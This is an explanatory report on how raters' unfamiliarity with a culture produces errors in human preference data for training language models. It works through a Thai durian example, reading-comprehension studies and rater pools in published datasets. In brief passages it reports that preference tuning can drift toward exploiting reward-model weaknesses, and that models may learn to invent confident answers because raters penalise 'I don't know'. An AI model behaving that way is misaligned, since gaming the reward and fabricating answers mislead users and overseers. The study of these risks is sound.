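# Rater cultural unfamiliarity as a source of error in human feedback

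## How human ratings train a model, and what counts as a rating error

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgement, in a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater, someone the developer pays or asks to judge a model's outputs, reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The developer then uses many of these ratings to train the model towards answers that raters approve of. This works only as far as raters can tell which answer is better. When an answer concerns a culture they do not know, they may reject a true statement because it looks strange or accept a false one because it looks plausible.

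"Golden Pillow" is the English name for Monthong, a Thai cultivar of durian, a large spiny fruit. Suppose a traveller tells a chatbot that a friend in Bangkok recommended trying a Golden Pillow, and asks where to get one. One answer correctly suggests a fruit stall, and another suggests the bedding section of a department store. A rater who has never heard of the cultivar will reasonably choose the department store, because the question seems to be about a pillow. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a test of Southeast Asian cultural knowledge, uses the same name in an example where the reader is told that Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall and has to infer that he did not buy bedding.

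Durian is well known in Thailand, where Monthong is the most popular commercial cultivar according to *Investigation of key chemical species from durian peduncles*. Monthong is also sold abroad. *Durian Fruits Discovered as Superior Folate Sources* reports using "Mon Thong (Golden pillow)" bought at a market in Munich.

### From a rater's choice to a tuned model

Before raters are involved, the developer trains the model to predict text and then to imitate example answers, so it can already answer questions. Imitation is limited because qualities like tone or politeness rarely have one right version to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the method, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

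The developer has a model generate two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks one. The prompt, the answers and the choice make up a preference pair. Liu and colleagues give a real example from the public dataset PRISM, in which models were asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder to check the latest news, and the rater preferred that answer. A rater who knew less about South African politics could easily have chosen the first answer, since Zuma held the office for years and the answer naming him is concise.

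The record of such a choice leaves out the rater's reasons and usually how sure the rater was. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which raters used an eight-step scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. For training, the developers still reduced each rating to a plain choice between the two. A rater who shops in Bangkok every week and a rater who is guessing can therefore produce the same training data.

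Training generates too many answers for people to rate them all, so developers next build a reward model, which predicts raters' approval. They take a language model and replace its final output layer with a small component that produces a single number, or score, for any prompt and answer. They then adjust the whole model until the answer raters chose in each pair tends to score higher than the one they rejected.

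Preference tuning comes last. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Without a brake it could drift into text that merely exploits weaknesses in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty. Tuning then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − τ · KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and τ sets the price of moving. None of this corrects a rater's mistake. The penalty slows a drift towards bedding departments just as it would slow a drift towards fruit stalls.

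Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the rated pairs. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), it uses the same underlying model of how choices arise, so a rater's mistaken choice also affects training under DPO.

Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows the exact mix of human and AI comparisons behind the latest models. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert reports that AI models now do some of the comparing and that academic work finds their labels perform comparably to human ones. The laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Alongside RLHF, the later stages of training include reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A program cannot check the answer to the traveller's question,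 so the person or model judging it has to know the fruit.

### The formula and its assumptions

The link between choices and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. If one scores higher by 1, its probability is about 73%; a lead of 2 gives about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, and a score has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the "loss", −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all the pairs.

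In the traveller's pair, suppose that at some point in training the fruit stall scores 1 above the department store, so the formula predicts that 73% of choices will go to the fruit stall. The loss is 0.31 if a rater who knows durian chooses the fruit stall, and 1.31 if a rater who does not know it chooses the department store. The pull on the gap between the two scores equals the probability the formula gave to the choice the rater did not make, so it is 0.27 after the right choice and 0.73 after the wrong one. The mistaken label pulls nearly three times as hard because the formula gave it a lower probability. A correct label with the same low probability would pull just as hard.

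The formula has no term for the rater. It gives each answer one score, the same for everybody, so when two raters choose differently, it treats the disagreement as random noise in how they read a shared scale of quality. It treats an even split among raters as a small gap in quality. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* describes a further restriction, that preferences must be transitive: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The standard loss also treats every choice as independent of the others, although Lambert notes that raters' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row.

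People who work with the formula know that it simplifies. One of the open questions Lambert lists for the field is whether disagreement between raters should count as noise or as signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the formula as useful for the simple loss it gives and says the score represents "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". This is a problem for the traveller's pair, because the rater may be using only the thought that pillows are bedding.

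### Fact, norm and value

Whether a disagreement between raters is noise, signal or a mistake depends on what they disagree about. The same problem arises in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Jiang and de Marneffe's *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorted raters' disagreements into ten categories, and found that some came from real uncertainty in what a sentence means and others from the raters' own biases or from quirks of the task. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that raters with different background knowledge can reach "divergent but reasonable judgments". But a reasonable judgment can still be wrong, like that of the rater who sends the traveller to the bedding floor.

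For answers that touch on a culture, it helps to ask what would settle the matter.

For **items of fact**, the word "error" applies without reservation. Monthong is a durian whatever the rater believes. The correct rating also depends on the prompt. If the traveller had been furnishing a bedroom, the department store would have been a fine suggestion. The durian question is a culture-specific item, meaning that nobody can judge it correctly without knowledge that mainly members of one culture have. A rater who gets it wrong for lack of that knowledge makes an unfamiliarity error. Calling the label an error is not a criticism of the rater, who may not have been asked about durian before being given the task.

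Errors are a little harder to identify when raters compare two answers. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If both answers had sent the traveller to buy bedding, a rater who picked the more polite one would have made no mistake. And a rater who picked the department store because the other answer was rude might know the fruit very well. So a single label cannot prove that a rater erred through unfamiliarity. That requires knowing why the rater chose the answer, or finding that raters who know the culture choose differently.

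Some items depend on local norms. In *Culturally Aware Natural Language Inference*, Huang and Yang (2023) give the example "I didn't leave a tip", which implies strong dissatisfaction where diners customarily tip but not where tipping is optional. They describe such inferences as "true in some cultural context but false in others", and their dataset, CALI, compares readings by raters in the United States and India. Suppose a user pastes in a restaurant review containing that sentence and asks whether the reviewer was unhappy. One answer is yes, and the other is that the sentence isn't enough to tell. An American rater and an Indian rater may choose differently, each with a sound understanding of how people talk at home. As long as the prompt doesn't say where the restaurant is, neither has made a mistake about the custom.

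Once the prompt or the user specifies the culture, for example by setting the restaurant in Chicago, one reading becomes wrong, and a rater who misses this because they don't know the custom makes the same kind of error as in the durian example. Even then, some ambiguity can remain. A visitor from Mumbai who leaves no tip in Chicago may only be following the habits of home, and it may be unclear from the prompt whose habits should guide the reading. A prompt that leaves the culture open also doesn't excuse every answer. The claim that people everywhere take a missing tip as a complaint is false whether or not the prompt names a place, because it is a factual claim about customs worldwide.

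Some disagreements between raters come from different values and would remain however much the raters knew. Suppose a hotel manager in Bangkok asks a chatbot for a notice about durian in guest rooms. One answer bans the fruit, and the other asks guests to wrap it well and eat it on the balcony. Two raters who have eaten durian all their lives could disagree about which is better, one thinking of the guests next door and the other of the guests who came partly for the durian. Both understand the item but want different things, so neither rating is an error. The developer still has to decide how to handle the disagreement, perhaps by following the majority or having the model ask the manager, but teaching the raters more about durian would not help.

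Real answers mix these categories. The hotel notice might also get a fact about the fruit wrong, so it works better to sort the particular points on which two answers differ than to sort whole answers. The training data doesn't record the categories. The fruit stall, the missing tip and the hotel notice all appear there as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

### Rejecting the true and accepting the false

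The rater in the fruit stall example rejects a correct answer, but unfamiliarity can also lead a rater to accept a false one. If an answer had told the traveller, fluently and with a note on the season, that a Golden Pillow is a kind of mango, a rater who knows no Thai fruit would have had no reason to object.

In the original pair, the rater rejects the true answer and rewards the false one with a single click. With other pairs, a rater may make only one of these errors. A true but odd-looking answer can lose to a bland one that contains nothing false, and a confident invention can beat an admission of not knowing. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in a philosophical paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that raters may prefer short, simple answers to scientific questions even when these mislead, and that a model may learn to make something up because raters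 would mark down "I don't know". Their example is science, and they present the problem as a risk, but a rater who does not know the culture is in much the same position as one who does not know the science.

The direction of an error matters because correcting one kind can increase the other. Raters who learn to be generous towards anything that looks foreign will stop penalising the fruit stall, but they will also accept the mango.

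### Correct according to whom?

One objection to calling a rating an error is that standards of correctness also come from a culture, and the people who set them have seldom been people at the margins. González Barman and colleagues provide support for this objection by arguing that a person's social position can affect even scientific knowledge. For example, primatologists long explained social hierarchies mainly by what male animals did, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field. Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas and others, they add that no sharp line separates values such as accuracy from moral and political values, which also play a part in deciding when to accept a hypothesis.

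I̶t is hard to get from there to the conclusion that nobody can be wrong about durian.

The newcomers in the primatology story could catch a mistake only because there was one. González Barman and colleagues also accept that judgments can be wrong. They hold that a plurality of perspectives helps to eliminate errors, and that objectivity does not require the absence of moral values.

Anyone can also check that the name "Monthong" is connected with durian. Thailand has a commercial stake in the name, but its opponents in a trademark dispute evidently knew of the connection too. Bangkok Post's *Protest over Chinese trademarking Thai durians name* reports that Thailand's Intellectual Property Department objected when Chinese businesses registered trademarks meaning "Monthong". The dispute was over who may use the name, and the products under the Chinese registrations included dried durian.

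People who live by a norm can judge whether a rater has read it correctly. American diners, for example, can say what a missing tip means in an American restaurant, and their answers settle the matter to the extent that they agree. Huang and Yang warn, however, that culture varies within a country by class, age and gender, and that a majority vote can over-represent larger or privileged groups. They set aside 30% of their sentence pairs because neither national group reached 75% agreement on a label. When insiders are this divided, it would be rash to call an outsider's reading an error.

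## Why unfamiliar content looks wrong to a reader

The rater who sends the traveller to the bedding department understands every word in the question and lacks only the knowledge that would make a fruit stall seem like an ordinary answer.

Psychologists have studied how people read culturally unfamiliar texts since the 1930s, mostly using stories and letters. Their work suggests that readers fill gaps in a text with what they already know, which leads them to interpret it as something familiar. It also suggests that reading gets harder where the text doesn't fit, and that readers may take this difficulty as a sign that the text is false or badly written. There is good evidence that readers fill gaps and misread, but the evidence that the difficulty makes them disbelieve the text is much less direct.

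### How readers fill the gaps

Writers leave out most of what they expect their readers to know. A letter about an American wedding doesn't explain why the bride has a ring. The reader supplies the explanation from a schema, a stored outline of how events of a certain kind usually go. *The Effect of Cultural Knowledge on Memory and Language* (Steffensen and Colker, 1982) describes a schema as a structure with slots that the details of a text fill as a person reads or listens. As the slots fill, the person has a sense of understanding, even though the schema may be the wrong one.

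In an early demonstration published in 1932, Frederic Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American folktale at longer and longer intervals. Their versions made more sense from an English point of view than the original did, because the readers had explained away the parts that seemed odd.

Steffensen (1981) argues in *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension* that readers who have no suitable schema can miss, forget or badly distort even plainly stated facts. They may forget a fact because they have nothing to connect it to, or distort it by fitting it into the schema for the most similar event in their own culture.

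Steffensen had one Indian woman and one American woman read part of a letter about an Indian wedding, one clause at a time, and say what they expected next. According to the letter, the bridegroom's parents "did not create any problem in the wedding" even though he was their only son. The Indian reader understood at once that the writer mentioned this because parents of an only son can make demands, and these had not. The American reader laughed in disbelief at the idea that parents might make trouble over an arranged wedding, then explained it by supposing that the son must be marrying beneath his station. When she read about gifts for the in-laws, she said, "At this point I'm willing to believe anything."

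Two readers can only illustrate the process, but the American reader's lack of knowledge made her too sceptical at one point and too trusting at another, and a rater can make both mistakes.

### The wedding letters

The letter came from a larger experiment, reported in *A cross-cultural perspective on reading comprehension* (Steffensen, Jogdeo and Anderson, 1978; journal version 1979). Adults from India and the United States each read two letters of similar structure, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding. After each letter, they did another task to clear their short-term memory and then wrote the letter out from memory as closely as they could.

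Earlier experimenters often gave two texts to a single group. In one experiment, American students recalled more of the important points of a Grimm fairy tale than of an Apache folktale. They may have lacked the background for the Apache tale, or it may be harder for anyone to follow.

Giving both letters to both groups, known as a balanced design, deals with this objection. If the Indian letter were harder, the Indian readers would have struggled with it too, and if they were slower at reading English, they would have been slower on both letters. Even together, these explanations can't account for each group doing better with the letter about a wedding from its own culture.

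Steffensen reports that each group read the letter about a wedding in its own culture faster and recalled more of it correctly. Readers also added more details that were not in that letter but were right for the culture. When they recalled the other letter, they made more errors that seriously distorted its content.

Some readers remembered a fact but missed why it mattered. The writer of the American letter was surprised that the men were in such good shape after being at a stag party until three in the morning. Eight Indian readers remembered only that there had been a stag party.

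Steffensen and Colker found the same pattern with speech. Fifteen Aboriginal women in northern Australia and fifteen American women in Illinois listened to two stories about illness. In one, a boy falls ill from spoiled food. In the other, the spirit of a sacred site puts bones into a man's body. Each group remembered more of the story from its own culture and distorted more of the other one. However, the Aboriginal women had some experience of Western treatment and found neither story particularly bizarre, while the American women knew nothing of Aboriginal medicine. If members of a dominant culture generally know less about others than others know about them, they will also make more unfamiliarity errors as raters.

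### A fight or a game of insults

People from the same country can also misread each other. For *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* (1981), Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues wrote a letter about "sounding", or playing the dozens. Players trade ritual insults, often about each other's mothers, in front of an audience that judges them. Reynolds and colleagues describe it as mainly a practice of Black American boys. In the letter, boys in a school lunch queue trade insults, others join in, and the gym teacher comes over to quiet things down.

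In the first experiment, 186 eighth-graders read the letter and summarised it. Fifty-five attended schools in Black working-class areas of Chicago, and 131 attended schools in white areas of Chicago and rural Illinois. Two judges sorted the summaries by whether they presented the episode as a fight or as verbal play. A summary could count as verbal play without naming sounding. The table gives the results of this experiment and of a second one that used an improved letter.

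| | Fight | Verbal play | Other, mostly unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, Black pupils | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| Experiment 1, white pupils | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| Experiment 2, Black pupils | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Experiment 2, white pupils | 22% | 10% | 68% |

White pupils in the first experiment wrote about a fight twice as often as Black pupils. But Black pupils also wrote about a fight slightly more often than about verbal play, so belonging to the culturally familiar group did not guarantee the intended reading.

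The letter's wording was part of the trouble. After interviewing 31 pupils in St Louis, the researchers concluded that phrases like "accidentally bumped" suggested real violence. They had also used a racial slur, meant as a friendly form of address between Black pupils, but together with the bumping it suggested a clash between Black and white pupils. So it would be unfair to count every "fight" reading as an error.

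For the second experiment they removed the slur and the bumping. They also removed the special terms for sounding, so that the result would not depend on who knew the vocabulary. Their new readers were 54 Black pupils in Memphis and 51 white pupils in rural Illinois, nine of whom they later excluded for not seriously attempting the task. This time the pupils had to write down everything they could remember. None of the Black pupils described a fight, compared with 22% of the white pupils. About 70% of each group gave no clear reading, perhaps because people trying to reproduce a text have less reason to interpret it.

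In another task, the pupils rated statements from 1 (the letter contained those very words) to 4 (the letter neither stated nor implied them). None of the statements came from the letter. Black pupils gave an average of 2.2 to statements that fitted sounding and 3.0 to statements that fitted a fight. White pupils gave 2.8 and 2.2 respectively. In answer to a later question, 43% of white pupils and 15% of Black pupils thought the onlookers had laughed because there was a fight.

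In the first experiment, the white pupils' summaries contained more of the letter's information than the Black pupils' did, so careless reading does not explain their misreadings. One white boy kept the word "dozens" from "The dozens were flying" but wrote that fists were flying by the dozens. He might well have passed a developer's screening test for raters if it covered only attention and general reading skill.

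This design was not balanced because it included no matching letter about a custom that only the white pupils knew. The second experiment also compared pupils from a southern city with pupils from the Illinois countryside, so the groups differed in more than race. Still, the difference between the groups was larger among boys alone, as one would expect if it came from knowing a game that mostly boys play.

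### From difficulty to disbelief

The readers of the wedding and sounding letters did not have to say whether the content was true, so their misreadings don't show whether unfamiliar content seems false. The nearest large body of evidence on this concerns the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after seeing it before. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the original experiment, in which Hasher and colleagues had people rate statements and then, two and four weeks later, rate a mixture of old and new ones. One of the statements they counted as true was that in Malaysia, when a man goes to jail for being drunk, his wife goes too. People rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether the statements were true or false.

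*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, repeating a statement raised its truth rating by a little over a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which Ye and colleagues call a small effect. This estimate corrects for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

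The leading explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for evidence of truth. According to the newer referential theory, which could also be true, people judge a statement by the related ideas it calls up in memory and by how well those ideas fit together, and repetition strengthens the links between them.

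Either explanation would put a true statement about a culture the rater doesn't know at a disadvantage. A rater who doesn't know that Monthong is a durian variety whose name means "golden pillow" would see no connection between a Golden Pillow and a fruit stall in the same sentence.

But the finding that repeated claims seem truer does not imply that unfamiliar claims seem less true. Suppose people rate new statements 4.0 on average on a seven-point scale and repeated ones 4.4. Repetition has raised belief, but it doesn't follow that 4.0 was too low. A new claim also need not be culturally unfamiliar, since people can meet a claim about their own town for the first time and find that it fits everything they know. Researchers could test directly whether cultural unfamiliarity makes claims seem less true by borrowing the design of the wedding letters and having members of two cultures rate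 true statements about both, with none repeated.

The link between ease and truth can also change. Ye and colleagues cite research in which participants came to associate ease with falsehood, and the effect reversed.

The effect of repetition on belief is more directly relevant to the false content that raters accept. Repetition increased belief in false statements (g = 0.33) about as much as in true ones (g = 0.46), and the difference was not statistically reliable. Some earlier researchers found the effect even in people who knew the relevant facts. A rater may have heard a stereotype about a country many times but never heard an accurate, obscure fact about it. An answer that relies on the stereotype could then seem more believable than it should.

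The effect was much smaller when participants had judged the truth of the statements at first exposure (g = 0.10) than when they had only read or heard them (g = 0.47). Most people pick up stereotypes in the second way, without being asked whether they are true.

Raters judge how well a text is written as well as whether it is true, and there is even less evidence about how unfamiliarity affects their judgments of writing. The American reader of the Indian letter could not work out whom the word "they" referred to, although Steffensen considers the grammar quite clear. "I mean, this sounds so foreign," the reader said. A rater in her place might have marked the letter down as badly written, but Steffensen did not ask her to judge the writing.

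### Why a rater may not notice

A rater who feels lost can slow down, look something up or choose "I do not understand" if the task offers that option. The rater in the durian example may not feel lost, and so may see no reason to do any of these.

In 1977 Richard Anderson and colleagues gave two ambiguous passages to students training to teach music or physical education. One passage could describe a prison break or a wrestling match, and the other an evening of cards or of woodwind music. The physical education students usually read them as being about wrestling and cards, and the music students as being about a prison break and woodwinds. Reynolds and colleagues recount that most of the students said they hadn't noticed any other interpretation while reading. Later researchers largely replicated the results, though more of their participants had noticed an alternative. Missing the other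 interpretation is therefore common but far from universal, and how often paid raters do so is unknown.

Readers who know the culture can be just as unaware that a text depends on cultural knowledge. The wedding letter contains the phrase "the marriage was arranged only a month ago", which could mean an arranged marriage or just the preparations. The American reader saw both meanings immediately, but the Indian reader saw only one. When Steffensen finally asked her whether this was an arranged marriage, she replied, "I didn't even think of it any other way." When Reynolds and colleagues told a Black pupil that white children had taken the sounding letter to be about a fight, he asked, "What's the matter? Can't they read?" Both readers understood the text correctly, but they probably wouldn't have warned anyone that it needed special knowledge.

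General knowledge of a culture may not be enough if the wrong schema comes to mind first. Steffensen's example is Kingsley Amis's novel *Lucky Jim*, which British readers take to be about class conflict. American readers tend to see a story about a young academic trying to keep his job, even though many of them know that Britain has a class system. She argues that once they settle on that story, they miss clues about class that they might otherwise have noticed. This is her observation about readers, not an experimental result.

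Even specialists can overlook culture-specific items. Reynolds and colleagues describe how researchers at their centre searched a standard reading test for questions biased against Black pupils. The researchers marked five as probably biased, and a statistical check found some bias in all five. But they missed the two questions that were most biased according to the check.

One of those two questions was about the meaning of "character" in a passage on the friendly people of Tonga. The official answer was "nature", which most white pupils chose. Black pupils often chose "style", a word more common in Black communities, and Reynolds and colleagues argue that this answer was not wrong. The writer of the answer key was in much the same position as a rater who marks down a sensible answer because it reflects a usage the rater doesn't share.

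In conversation, a puzzled look can reveal a misunderstanding, but Steffensen points out that a reader's misunderstanding goes uncorrected. The rater who clicks on the department store gets no correction either, because they never meet the traveller who came home with a cushion.

### From reading studies to rating work

All this evidence comes from studies of recall and belief, in which no participant was paid to compare two AI answers. Several features of paid comparison work could make unfamiliarity matter more or less.

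Raters can usually look at the answers while they judge them, so they depend less on memory, which could make a large difference. Reynolds and colleagues describe an experiment in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a fire at a power station. Their views had little influence when they were tested straight after reading, but a week or two later they distorted the passage to fit their beliefs. A rater who decides within minutes would avoid such distortions, but could still misread an answer on first reading.

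Comparing answers may also help. The readers of the sounding letter saw only the letter, but a rater with the durian pair sees an answer that mentions a fruit stall, which could suggest that a Golden Pillow is something to eat. The rater could equally take the fruit stall for a silly mistake by the model, and if both answers recommend bedding, the comparison offers no clue.

The effect of time pressure is hard to predict. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in the truth effect between people who had five seconds or less to judge a statement and people who had unlimited time. But only a small share of their results came from such short limits, and nearly all the research was done in Europe and North America. A rater in a hurry has less chance to check a strange claim, but a rater with more time can use it to defend a wrong reading, as the American woman did when she explained the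 in-laws' behaviour by imagining that their son was marrying the chambermaid.

Search would help a rater who suspects that "Golden Pillow" is a name, but a rater who is sure it means bedding has no reason to look it up. Search results can also contain a popular misconception, which may become more believable each time the rater sees it.

Raters may also learn about unfamiliar content as they rate it. Rubínová, Blank and colleagues (2020), in *Schema and deviation effects in remembering repeated unfamiliar stories*, found that people could build a complex new schema for an unfamiliar kind of story from four variations. Someone who rates many answers about Thai food might learn a lot about durian in the same way. But some of those answers will be false, and a rater who has learned from them could find the next false answer easier to believe.

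## Who rates the answers, and what they are allowed to know

The developer's choice of raters and the way it assigns work determine whether anyone who knows durian sees the traveller's question. If the question goes to someone who doesn't know the fruit, the risk of a mistaken rating depends largely on whether the project's rules let that person look up "Golden Pillow" or skip the question.

Developers who publish preference data usually report how many raters they used and how many countries the raters came from. These figures are easy to compare, but readers can learn little from them about which raters judged which answers.

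### Six datasets

Four of the best-known datasets are now historical. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the data behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) presents a volunteer project. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) designed *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to widen participation and link every rating to a profile of the rater.

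Two large datasets date from 2025. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta's Community Alignment, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents data from the chip maker Nvidia.

| Dataset | Raters | Languages | Education | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40; ten nationalities among the 19 who answered a survey | Over 96% English | 89% of those surveyed had a degree | Tests that included agreement with the researchers |
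| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 by one count, all in the US; 28 people gave over 80% of the feedback | English | 71% of the 28 had a degree | The most prolific workers on one platform; later also a second platform |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | Online volunteers, 270 of whom answered a survey | Several, but mainly English and Spanish | Varied | People volunteered |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500, born in 75 countries and living in 38 | About 99% English | 59% had a degree | Quotas by country; UK and US samples matched to the census |
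| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 66% of comparisons not in English | 74–82% had finished post-secondary education, depending on the country | English required; tests of attention |
| HelpSteer3, 2025 | Over 6,400 in 77 countries or regions | About 20% of items in 13 languages other than English | A relevant degree for science items | Separate requirements for science, code and languages |

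Some of the details about Anthropic come from later comparisons by Kirk and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, and from *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training data.

Only 17% of the InstructGPT raters who replied to the survey gave their nationality as American, while 22% said Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. About half the pool did not reply, and 22% of those who did is about four people. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts Filipinos and Bangladeshis at 50% of OpenAI's raters, but this survey supports only 44%, and only among those who replied.

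PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, partly because the researchers wanted census-matched samples and could get them only there. Nobody reported living in India or China. Thirteen participants were born in Southeast Asia, none of them in Thailand, and none reported living in the region. Some other regional groups come largely from one country. For example, 91 of the 118 participants born in Africa are South African.

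HelpSteer3 has raters in 77 countries or regions, but most of that variety comes from the raters who judged code or languages other than English. For the General items, which cover everyday requests in English, 57% of the raters were in the United States, and about 89% were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. Egypt supplied 15% of the coding raters and almost none of the General ones.

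The durian question shows why the number of countries represented is a poor guide to what raters know. Durian also grows in the Philippines, so OpenAI's forty contractors may well have included someone who knew the fruit, while PRISM, with far more countries, had only seven people born in the Philippines. Where raters live now is also an imperfect guide, since a rater in Chicago may have grown up in Bangkok.

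The make-up of a rater pool can change which model ranks highest. When Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by the ratings of different groups, one model fell seven places among participants from Asia and another rose seven among those from Africa. But the dataset has only 60 participants born in Asia, and even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. The researchers also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the US population was at least as high as when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. These results don't separate differences in knowledge from differences in taste, because the participants mostly discussed personal values and controversies.

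### What the laboratories publish

For a few years, leading laboratories regularly published tables of their raters' demographics, so readers could see how narrow the pools were. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a mixed group who were "more likely to be White and American". Google's *LaMDA* (2022) states that its raters may not fully reflect the people who use the model. All the raters for DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language.

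Anthropic's more recent statements contain less detail about raters. *Decoding Alignment* quotes the one for Claude 3, released in 2024, according to which Anthropic uses several "data work platforms" to engage and manage workers, whose tasks include choosing preferred outputs and probing for vulnerabilities. The statement for Claude 4, from 2025, is similar. The quoted passage gives no number of raters and no countries, languages or levels of education. It also doesn't specify which raters receive which items, so readers can't tell whether a question about Thai food would reach anyone who knows Thai food.

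The public datasets are therefore the best evidence of how such work is organised, though commercial projects may do it better or worse.

### Screening for agreement, attention and English

OpenAI screened candidate raters for InstructGPT in four ways. The researchers measured how often candidates agreed with them when flagging sensitive text and when ranking several answers to the same prompt. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers wanted a team that could cover many groups, but they could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

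The last of these tests could widen the pool of raters, because it favours people who know different communities, but the agreement tests could narrow it. If the researchers took "Golden Pillow" to mean bedding, a candidate who correctly chose the fruit stall would lose a point. One such disagreement would not exclude anybody, because the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement, but a candidate whose background led to many of them could fail.

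Some evidence suggests that the screening did little harm overall. OpenAI also hired raters from the same vendors without screening them. Their preferences among models were similar to those of the screened raters, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, against 73%). This is reassuring about ordinary prompts but is weaker evidence about culture-specific ones, because ratings of those could be wrong without noticeably changing an average over a large and almost entirely English set.

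Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose the raters who had done the most work from a group that Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform had already certified as reliable. They did not screen raters for agreement, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. These raters had more freedom to disagree with the researchers than OpenAI's raters did, but they all lived in one country.

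Meta tested whether raters were paying attention by showing them sets of answers in which only one was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, for instance, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and a text about a Mediterranean cruise. Meta removed more than 350 raters who failed multiple tests. These tests catch raters who click without reading, but a careful rater who has never heard of durian would pass them all.

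Staff at Meta and its vendor also graded the raters' written reasons for their choices as high, medium or low quality. This could expose some unfamiliarity errors, since a rater who writes "the user wants a pillow" has revealed the mistake. But an auditor who shares the rater's assumption would find the reason clear and miss the mistake.

Projects also select raters for their English, even when the work is multilingual. PRISM recruited only English speakers. Community Alignment's raters could judge answers in Hindi or Portuguese, but they had to read their instructions and write their reasons in English so that the vendor could check the work. Nvidia's multilingual raters also had to justify their choices in English. The field has long expected raters to know English well. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes suitable raters as educated people with excellent English.

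An office worker in Bangkok who speaks English knows durian as well as anyone, so the filter does no harm for that item. It matters more for knowledge found mainly among older people or people with little schooling. Zhang and colleagues wanted each country's raters to resemble its users of generative AI, and found education the hardest characteristic to balance. In India, 82% of their raters had finished post-secondary education. Raters over 55 had such trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. A question about how a village in Bihar arranges a funeral might go to Indian raters who have never helped to arrange one.

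### How an item reaches a rater

In Anthropic's project, raters wrote their own messages to the model and then chose between two replies. PRISM worked similarly. It asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good because they wanted people's own views.

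Raters who write their own prompts know what they meant, which removes one source of misunderstanding, but they may still not know the answer. The traveller asks about the Golden Pillow because they don't know what it is, so if they were also the rater, the department store would still look like the sensible reply. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge wider concerns about whether participants can judge factual accuracy. Self-written prompts also limit the subjects that come up. Raters who all live in the United States can ask about Thailand, but mostly as outsiders.

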